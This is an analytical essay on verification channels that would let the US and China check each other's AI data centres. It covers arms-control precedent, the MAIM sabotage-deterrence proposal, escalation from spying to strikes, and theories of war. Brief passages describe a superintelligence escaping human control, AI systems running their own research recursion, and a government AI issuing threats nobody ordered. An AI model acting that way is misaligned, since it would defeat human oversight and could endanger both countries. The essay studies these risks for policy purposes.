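# Verification channels between rival AI powers: keeping coercion from becoming armed conflict

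## What a verification channel is and what it would be for

The United States and China are both building very large data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), and neither government can tell from outside what the other will use them for. Satellite photographs show the size of the halls, the cooling plant and the new power lines, but almost nothing about the work the chips will do. The same site could run a commercial chatbot or produce an AI system that the builder's armed forces hope will give them a permanent lead. If the rival government wrongly assumes the site is for a chatbot, it may fall behind without knowing it, and if it wrongly assumes a bid for dominance, it may threaten or even attack an ordinary business.

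A verification channel is a standing arrangement through which rival states exchange claims about their AI activity and can check them. The state building a site would say what the site does, and its rival would test part of that statement. "High-fidelity verification channel" is not an established term in diplomacy or arms control. The idea combines two older tools, the crisis hotline and arms-control verification. A hotline, like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, carries messages between leaders quickly but cannot show that they are true. Arms-control verification includes the declarations, satellite surveillance and inspections that the two governments used for decades to check each other's missiles.

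Some nuclear treaties came fairly close to combining the two. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, paired data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections with a bilateral commission where either side could raise doubts. The commission mattered as much as the inspections. The 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after its own commission failed to resolve accusations of violations. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that such disputes should be handled early and quietly, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public. New START has since expired without a replacement, and China was never a party to it.

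### What a data centre gives away

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute, which is the processing power used to train and run them. Most compute comes from specialised AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it often takes weeks and thousands of chips. The developer then adjusts the model's behaviour (fine-tuning) and puts it to use (inference). In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues identify compute as the input governments can most easily control, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to track. The largest models at that time took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create.

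That footprint is visible but hard to interpret. The same chips can train a model, run it for customers or run it for an army. According to Harack and colleagues, an observer with substantial data on how the hardware is working would struggle to classify the work reliably, even if nobody were trying to hide anything. Developers can also split one training run across several data centres, so a modest site may be part of a large run, and better algorithms get more capability from the same number of chips. Satellites and spies can establish the broad outline of a rival's investment, but they are unlikely to provide consistent, reliable knowledge of every computation in its data centres. Harack and colleagues therefore conclude that a state cannot reliably verify rules on AI without the other side's cooperation.

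The watching government most wants to know whether the builder is making a bid for dominance. Even if the builder cooperates, no check can settle that directly, because intentions can't be observed. Harack and colleagues therefore leave declarations of belief or intent out of their analysis. A channel has to work with claims about things that leave a physical or computational trace, such as how many chips a site holds or whether a run stayed below an agreed size.

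Some claims are much harder to support than others. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it. To show that it lacks one, or that no hidden team is working on one, it must supply many kinds of evidence, and some doubt will remain. Counting chips helps a little, because a country has only so many of them. The more chips the other side can account for in permitted work, the fewer remain for anything else. Secret chip production would make that count less reliable.

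### Telling, watching, judging and spying

A verification channel has to separate four activities that people who discuss AI agreements often confuse. Communication means sending a claim to another government. Monitoring means gathering data that bear on the claim. Verification means judging the claim against the data. Espionage means taking data without the other side's consent.

Definitions of verification vary. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines it as both gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement. Arms Control Today's *Witness for the Prosecution* separates the two steps and reserves "verification" for a judgement at the political level. The narrower definition is more helpful here because gathering and judging can each go wrong independently.

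A case from 1997 has all of these steps. On 16 August instruments recorded a seismic event in the general area of Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic nuclear test site. By late August, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the press was reporting that American officials suspected a secret underground test, which Russia strongly denied. Seismologists had located the event within days, in an area where it could only have been an earthquake. Although Russia had sent its claim and the data were in hand by the end of August, the CIA did not announce its judgement that there had been no nuclear explosion until early November, eleven weeks after the event, and even then it would not say whether the event was an earthquake.

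Consent separates monitoring from espionage, so a treaty can turn one into the other. Arms-control negotiators use the phrase "national technical means" for a state's use of its own satellites and sensors to observe another. Mayhew and colleagues trace these means to intelligence work, and note that the two US–Soviet agreements of 1972, on missile defences and on missile launchers, relied on them exclusively. In most later treaties the parties also promised not to obstruct them, for example by deliberate concealment. The satellites worked as before, but each state had agreed to stay visible to them in return for limits on the other side.

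Krass, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 1985, described an old disagreement in which Washington regarded promises to disarm without adequate control as empty gestures, while Moscow regarded attempts to verify military activity without disarmament as tantamount to espionage. The Soviet argument also applies to AI, because the United States and China have no treaty that limits AI development. A channel that simply opened data centres to foreign inspection would expose each country without restraining the other. A channel could instead begin with claims that each side volunteers. This would be easier to accept but weaker, since a state could leave out anything it wanted to hide.

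### Five measures of fidelity

Fidelity is how much governments can rely on a channel. It has five parts, and a channel can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What goes wrong | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | The check finds nothing although a state is cheating. | Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, which came to light in 1991, while safeguards concentrated on the sites it had declared, as Mayhew and colleagues recount. |
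| False alarms | The check points to a violation that never happened. | American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test in August 1997. |
| Delay | The right answer comes too late to act on. | The CIA ruled that test out about eleven weeks after the event. |
| Authenticity | A message or a measurement is not what it appears to be. | The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from 1996 to 2002 on inspecting surplus weapons material without settling how to authenticate the equipment, according to Mayhew and colleagues. |
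| Leakage | The checker learns secrets that have nothing to do with the claim. | Inspectors who visit a base to look at one weapon may see others, as UNIDIR points out. |

AI makes it harder to tell whether a signal is authentic. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS just before the two presidents met in May 2026, calls for a standing US–China channel for AI incidents in national security. Leaders may need such a channel to find out whether an apparent signal is official policy, a machine's error or deliberate manipulation. Hotline operators in the 1960s also had to worry about forged messages, but not about a genuine government system generating a threat nobody ordered.

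Improving one measure can worsen another. A government that treats every oddity as suspicious will miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. Waiting for more data reduces both kinds of error but delays the decision. More access improves almost every measure but risks leaking more sensitive information.

George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, told Congress in testimony on the 1987 missile treaty, quoted by Harack and colleagues, that absolute verification does not exist and that the question is whether the checks do the job. UNIDIR's standard is that they should have a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. UNIDIR also observes that mistrust makes this standard harder to meet. Enemies can see even a small or accidental breach as dangerous, and they are the states most anxious to keep inspectors away from their military affairs.

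For AI, getting a verdict in time may be the hardest part. If a training run lasts some weeks, a verdict as slow as the one in 1997 could arrive after the model already exists. An accurate channel that took months to produce a verdict might be useless in a crisis, though it could still help in judging past conduct.

### Coercion, and what reliable information does for it

Rival states seldom wait for evidence before they try to coerce each other. Coercion means using threats or limited harm to change what a rival does, short of defeating it by force. In deterrence, a state threatens a penalty to keep its rival from starting something. For example, Washington might warn that it will end all chip sales if Beijing begins a certain training run. In compellence, a state applies pressure until its rival stops or reverses something already under way. Washington might end the sales after the run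 began and resume them when it stopped. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, proposed in 2025, is a form of deterrence in which AI powers threaten to sabotage each other's projects to keep each other from seeking dominance.

When pressure fails, a government can give up or escalate, meaning take harsher steps. Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, with actions listed in order of severity. An important rung is the point where the conflict becomes kinetic, meaning it involves physical military force, such as a missile strike, as opposed to a cyberattack or sanctions.

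A coercive demand to stop works only if the rival expects the pressure to end once it complies, so the coercing state has to be able to see the compliance. If Beijing halted a training run but had no way of showing it, Washington would keep up the pressure and Beijing would have gained nothing by giving in. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that deterrence, assurance and arms control all depend on credible information, such as evidence that a state has not turned its civilian computing resources to military use, or that it is not building a superintelligence.

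A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Harack gives two reasons why a government might fear a rival having one. The system could give the rival a decisive and permanent military advantage, or it could escape human control, which would be a disaster for both countries. He says nobody knows how likely either outcome is. But a government could act on these fears without thinking either outcome likely. The prospect of permanent inferiority is a classic motive for preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, who thought that some states might find the arrival of AI threatening enough to call for a nuclear response.

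Harack and colleagues also quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation about to acquire an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it, to forestall a desperate first strike by an enemy who still has a chance. He added that there must be some possible way to renounce it. The case for a verification channel rests largely on that condition, because a private decision to hold back does not reassure an enemy who cannot see it.

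The argument covers only a state that is willing to hold back. If the builder is trying to get permanently ahead, an accurate channel will confirm the rival's fears, and a dishonest builder may use the channel to obtain what UNIDIR calls a "clean bill of health". UNIDIR also says that verification can do little to deter a state that does not care whether others catch it, and that the other parties need separate means of responding.

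In late 2026 the United States and China were competing while also holding talks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes a contest for global leadership in which Washington restricts China's access to high-end chips but licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed, in China, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Trump has declared his opposition to any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The governments had already agreed in September to hold an AI dialogue, due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They had also agreed to open a line for AI incidents. The White House announcement,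 quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describes the line as a communication channel and does not mention checks. The American texts use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese version uses "AI".

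## How pressure between AI rivals can climb from spying to military strikes

Neither the 2026 talks nor the incident line settles what Washington or Beijing would do if it believed the other was about to build a superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that it would threaten to sabotage the project and, if necessary, carry out the threat. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, introduced this idea as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. They arranged the means of disabling a rival's AI project as an escalation ladder, from espionage to hostilities that may have little to do with AI. Much of the criticism since then concerns whether a government could ever know enough about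 a rival's project to threaten it sensibly.

### Why a government might threaten sabotage

MAIM rests on the two fears that Harack described, of a rival's lasting military dominance and of a system that escapes human control. Either gives other governments reason to treat a rival's AI project as an emergency. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry more about the speed of weapons development than about any particular weapon. If only one state had AI scientists and engineers better than people, it could design weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and some of those weapons might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja think that state's promises would not help much, since nobody could enforce them afterwards. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use a superintelligence only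 for peaceful purposes.

Their most plausible route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then grow into a gap nobody could close. A recursion is also the activity singled out for sabotage under MAIM.

The threat means little unless sabotage is feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja think it is, because the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to rush, so in theory the two sides hold each other back.

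The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. But under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack a project that has not yet harmed anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It is also somewhat unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, separates the claim that states will behave this way from the claim that they should. A reader can accept the first claim without accepting the second.

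### Spying and the cybersecurity dilemma

Espionage is the first step in escalation because a government has to find a project, and learn how far along it is, before it can act against it. The target usually doesn't notice. When it does, it finds an intruder in an AI company's network and perhaps some record of which machines the intruder reached. That record seldom shows why the intruder was there. The intruder may want to measure progress, copy the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), or secure a way in for later sabotage.

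Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict who later advised the Biden White House on AI, applied the security dilemma to hacking in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. The security dilemma is an older idea from international relations, in which one state's defensive preparations frighten another into making its own. In Buchanan's version, a state breaks into foreign networks for defensive reasons, to learn what threats it faces. The victim discovers the intrusion and cannot distinguish it from the opening stage of an attack, since an attacker would need the same access. It prepares for the worse possibility, often by breaking into the other side's networks, which frightens the original intruder in turn. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber attack as a "lesser included case" of espionage. Anyone who has broken into a system to read it has usually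 done much of the work needed to damage it.

A state that detects a rival's intrusion into its AI projects can reasonably suspect that the rival plans more than spying. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to steal artificial general intelligence (AGI) technology if China gets it first. AGI usually means AI that performs as well as people across a wide range of tasks. An American intrusion meant only to find out whether China was near AGI would look to Beijing much like preparation to steal the technology.

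The victim of spying will probably tighten its security and may break into the other side's networks in return. Tighter security is sensible for any company with secrets, but it leaves the rival with less information and more reason to worry. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), notes that Washington and Moscow tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, and that botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation. The United States and China may not be as tolerant of spying on AI companies, because access that reveals a rival's progress can also help the side doing the spying catch up.

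A verification channel could remove part of the motive for spying. If Beijing supplied a count of chips that Washington could check, American agencies would have less need to break in to find the number. Any intrusion that Beijing still discovered would then look more clearly hostile, which would be useful information but would do little to ease tensions.

### From covert sabotage to open hostilities

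Covert sabotage looks to a project's engineers like ordinary failure, such as a training run that fails or a model that performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this stage of escalation to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while the operators' instruments showed nothing wrong. Large training runs also fail without sabotage. A developer may mistake real sabotage for a bug, in which case the sabotage doesn't work as a warning, or it may blame a rival for a bug and persuade its government to retaliate for an attack that never happened. Delaney suggests that China might falsely claim to have tampered with American models, and that even this could stop Washington from trusting them with sensitive work.

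Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage deters a developer no matter who carries it out. That is true of deterrence, but they also expect early attacks to serve as warnings that a rival has crossed a line, and an anonymous warning about an unstated line is hard to interpret. The saboteur would need a private way to admit the attack and explain its reasons. An innocent government would need a way to deny involvement and be believed, which a hotline alone can't provide.

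When an overt cyberattack shuts down a data centre or its power supply, the target knows that somebody has attacked it but not how far the attack will go. Data centres draw on the same electricity grids as towns, hospitals and military bases, so an operation against one training run could look like the start of an assault on the whole country's infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think this could deter Beijing from attempting the sabotage at all. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same sort of threat to support their own position, arguing that no rival has taken down the American grid even though Washington has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to put data centres in remote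 places, where an attack would hurt fewer bystanders and cause less outrage.

A missile or drone strike on a data centre or power plant crosses the threshold into armed force. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some leaders to consider a strike if quieter methods failed, although they think strikes would probably be unnecessary. Nobody would mistake a strike for an accident. But during the minutes that a long-range missile is in the air, the target government may not know what kind of warhead it carries or whether more are coming, and a nuclear-armed government might have to decide how to respond before it finds out. Even if it waited, it would be under great pressure to hit back at the attacker's data centres or at the bases that launched the strike.

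Data centres have already been attacked in a war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones directly struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The attacks caused structural damage and cut power, and the outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). The Uptime Institute, an industry body, judged this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure.

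Iran was able and willing to attack a data centre, but it was already fighting and was not trying to stop a rival's AI project. A peacetime attack by China or the United States on the other's territory would be a far graver decision and a much larger operation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

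Even discussion of strikes can cause misunderstanding. A CNAS report recommends that Washington hold a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project. The recommendation does not mention strikes, but an AI-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described the report as suggesting them. An official in Beijing who saw only the entry would get an alarming idea of what Washington was considering, and would have no quick way to find out whether strikes were American policy.

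Hendrycks and colleagues place wider hostilities at the top of the ladder, where states threaten assets unrelated to AI and climb their existing ladders for conventional and nuclear conflict. By then the target may no longer be able to tell what would satisfy the attacker, or whether stopping its AI project would end the fighting. Rivals could also skip the lower rungs if they were already fighting over something else. Delaney thinks that attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun over Taiwan.

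### Trade controls and copied models

The pressure that Washington and Beijing openly applied to each other's AI industries in 2026 was mostly economic, and none of it was military. Delaney leaves sanctions and export controls off his list of attacks on AI projects and mentions them in a note as a different kind of pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues treat chip controls as nonproliferation, a separate part of their strategy that aims to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

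The United States already restricted the export of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to chips abroad entirely. American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models' abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.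 A developer can do this through an ordinary customer account, without obtaining the weights.

On 16 October 2026 China also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. American policy is also unsettled. In September CNAS (2026) was still collecting its experts' views on whether and how to restrict China's access to leading chips.

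Trade measures can affect escalation without being a step in it. Delaney expects China to leave American projects alone partly because it may be confident that it can follow closely behind, perhaps with stolen models. He adds that a shortage of compute may keep China from competing even with the same models. Tighter chip controls worsen that shortage, so they slow China down but also weaken one of its reasons for patience. The remote-access rule may also leave Washington with less information, because Chinese work that runs on American chips in other countries is probably easier to learn about than the same work done in China on Chinese chips.

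### Whether threats of sabotage would work

MAIM requires each government to recognise when the other's project has become dangerous. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, doubts that either could. Compute, chips and data centres are the easiest things to track, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model needed much less money and infrastructure than the leading American models, and it surprised senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Washington might also see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage it.

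If a breakthrough took only days, a frightened government might attack on a guess because it had no time to wait for better evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is plenty of time to disrupt it. They also argue that poor visibility would push states into early or mistaken escalation with or without MAIM, so critics should blame the race. This seems fair, but if the danger comes from poor visibility, threatening sabotage does not remove it, and the most useful parts of MAIM are the ones that would help each side see what the other is doing. Those include AI-assisted inspections of data centres, which were still only a proposal when Arnold wrote.

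A second difficulty is knowing what would provoke an attack. Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable red line, the launch of a weapon. Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent in AI, where a country could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, without any single step seeming to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state designed the next generation on their own, would be clear enough to warrant disruption. They add that vague lines can still deter. Delaney lists the lack of clear lines as an objection but makes the same point about Russian aircraft. Russia is more careful than it would otherwise be, even though nobody has specified exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

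The comparison is not very reassuring. Everyone understands that flying a military aircraft into another country's airspace is a provocation, even if the exact consequences are unclear. But training a large model is an ordinary commercial activity, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, and a company could gradually automate its research without any official deciding to race for dominance. Vagueness deters a government that roughly knows what would provoke its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks to clarify the lines, and these would be more useful if the two sides could agree on checkable signs of a recursion.

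Wildeford and Delaney point out that a victim of sabotage could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere, and a determined government might put the next ones underground. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, another RAND commentary, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter such a government in the first place. It would lose its project whether it halted under threat or carried on and was attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

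Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone. Threatening projects that use especially risky methods gives developers a reason to choose safer ones, and a state that defies the threat must spend heavily on protecting its sites, which leaves less for research. If it hardens them anyway and rejects demands for transparency and negotiation, they say, others will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. The hardening seems less conclusive than that, because RAND analysts recommend the same precaution to a United States that wants only to avoid a war, and a rival couldn't tell the motive by looking at a reinforced data centre. The refusal to be transparent is better evidence, though a government may be protecting secrets that have nothing to do with dominance.

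### How likely an attack is

Delaney gives rough probabilities for MAIM's premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold. He also assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, though he says the same logic would apply with the roles reversed.

| Premise | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States builds a superintelligence. | About 70% | A small lead could grow very quickly once AI does the research. | Even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome China's nuclear deterrent. |
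| China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months. | About 60% | China would not trust Washington to respect its sovereignty. | China would fear retaliation, and may expect to catch up anyway. |
| The United States backs down and does not risk a world war. | About 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. | Washington may think that China is bluffing. |

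Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25% for the whole sequence (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252). The same figures give about 17% for the more dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.168). These are one researcher's judgements, and the premises are not fully independent, since, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. The 17% also covers attacks short of a missile strike, because his list of possible attacks begins with cyberattacks.

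In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) develop a framework for judging when a state might go to war over AGI and apply it to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place them at the low extreme among writers on the subject and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme.

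Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the framework's four variables in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). The first is the expected shift in the balance of power, including its size, speed and duration. A slow shift gives the weaker side time to adapt. The others are how well the available attacks would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. This last variable includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting. An attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think that change will be rapid and the first state to get there will stay ahead. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war.

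All of these beliefs could be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let anyone disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that leaders who expect it to do so might still act on that expectation. Clark sees a problem for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack, but keeping them uninformed is not an attractive alternative. Advisers could at least be candid about how uncertain it is that AI would give a decisive advantage.

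Burdette and Demelash's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, like the paper's earlier version, also concludes that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This fits poorly with the usual picture of MAIM, in which the trailing state sabotages the leader. If the leader is the likelier attacker, a verification channel also has to carry reliable information about the trailing state's projects, and an honest report that the trailing state was catching up might not calm the leader.

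### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways a government can avert an attack on AGI projects into three groups: making the attack look likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and reassuring the potential attacker. Threats of punishment are the least dependable against covert attacks because the victim may not know whom to punish.

Mazarr would replace MAIM's threats with a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and would back this by being more open about their intentions. Each would gather as much intelligence as possible about the other's AI programmes, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, the United States would make its AI industry and society harder to disrupt by dispersing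 and protecting data centres, improving cybersecurity, and preparing to recover from attacks. Mazarr thinks MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, while MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent.

His case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. He expects many small advances, with some fields moving well ahead of others and delays of years before better AI turns into working weapons or factories. An attack at any single moment would then not save a country from domination. He acknowledges that perceptions could change if a profound threshold did appear. A fast recursion of the sort that worries Hendrycks would be such a threshold, and the assurances would then have to hold when each side had the most reason to doubt them.

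Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also favor resilience. They propose that the United States make its AI industry better able to survive an attack and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals acquire them, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This requires less of Beijing than MAIM or mutual restraint does because Washington could do it alone, but for the same reason it gives Beijing little reassurance about American intentions.

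Reassurance is hard to give in any case. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A country that had gained overwhelming power might face few consequences for breaking a promise that seems risky to break today, and the leaders who made the promise might have changed their minds or left office. Patell and Guest are more hopeful where rivals are unsure that such power is possible or that Washington would abuse it, because modest reassurance might then be enough to keep those rivals from attacking.

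Protection and openness also conflict. Mazarr's protective measures include hiding parts of the AI industry, yet his plan also needs each country to know a great deal about the other's. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in and a cyberattack would work well enough to make missiles unnecessary. That is strange advice for a company that also has to keep out criminals and terrorists. People who would rather see the United States race should want the data centres hardened. Delaney considers research into verification worth doing on either view, and it might let a government protect a site while still showing a rival what the site is for.

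## How misread intentions lead to an attack, and what reliable information changes

Showing a rival what a data centre is for can prevent an attack only if the rival would have attacked because it misunderstood the centre's purpose. A rival that understands the purpose correctly but fears being left far behind may attack anyway. Political scientists developed most of this theory with missiles, navies and territory in mind, and writers on AI now borrow heavily from it.

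### Why rational governments fight at all

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so two sensible governments ought to be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two players who must divide $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than war would. More generally, suppose one state would win a war with probability w, and that by fighting it would lose the equivalent of a share a of the prize and its opponent would lose a share b. Both then prefer peace whenever the first state gets a share between w − a and w + b. That range exists as long as fighting causes some loss.

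So even a bitter quarrel doesn't explain a war unless something keeps the two sides from finding a deal inside the range, or from sticking to one. Fearon thinks two obstacles can do this even when leaders are perfectly rational. The first is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to misstate it. If both players in the example feel certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. The second is a commitment problem, in which one side will later have good reason to break the deal and no court can make it keep its word.

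A verification channel deals directly with private information, but it is much less clear how it could help with a commitment problem, which may be the larger worry for AI. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's two obstacles to analyze a race for superintelligence and concludes that both raise the risk of a pre-emptive war, commitment problems especially.

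### Fear that looks like ambition

The security dilemma, which Buchanan applied to hacking, makes private information more dangerous because defensive and aggressive preparations look alike. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. The Germans were well aware of this threat, which the British often overlooked.

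Jervis thinks the dilemma does most harm when leaders don't realise they are in it. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that its rival knows this too. It then takes the rival's objections as proof of aggression, since an innocent country would have nothing to object to. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, made almost the same argument to a Senate committee, saying that only a guilty nation would feel threatened by the new NATO alliance. An American official could easily reason the same way about American AI companies, which are private businesses with customers. But Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power because of a program that played the board game Go.

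Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It omitted the possibility that neither would build.

Governments can also go wrong by judging a rival's intentions too charitably. Jervis argues that British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War to see a hostile power as a frightened one, and so treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Even a leader who knows about the security dilemma needs evidence of whether a rival is frightened or aggressive.

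A leader can wait longer for evidence if being wrong would not be disastrous. In the American debate over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union led for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. People who expect superintelligence to arrive gradually disagree in much the same way with people who expect a sudden leap, and those who expect a leap will act on weaker evidence.

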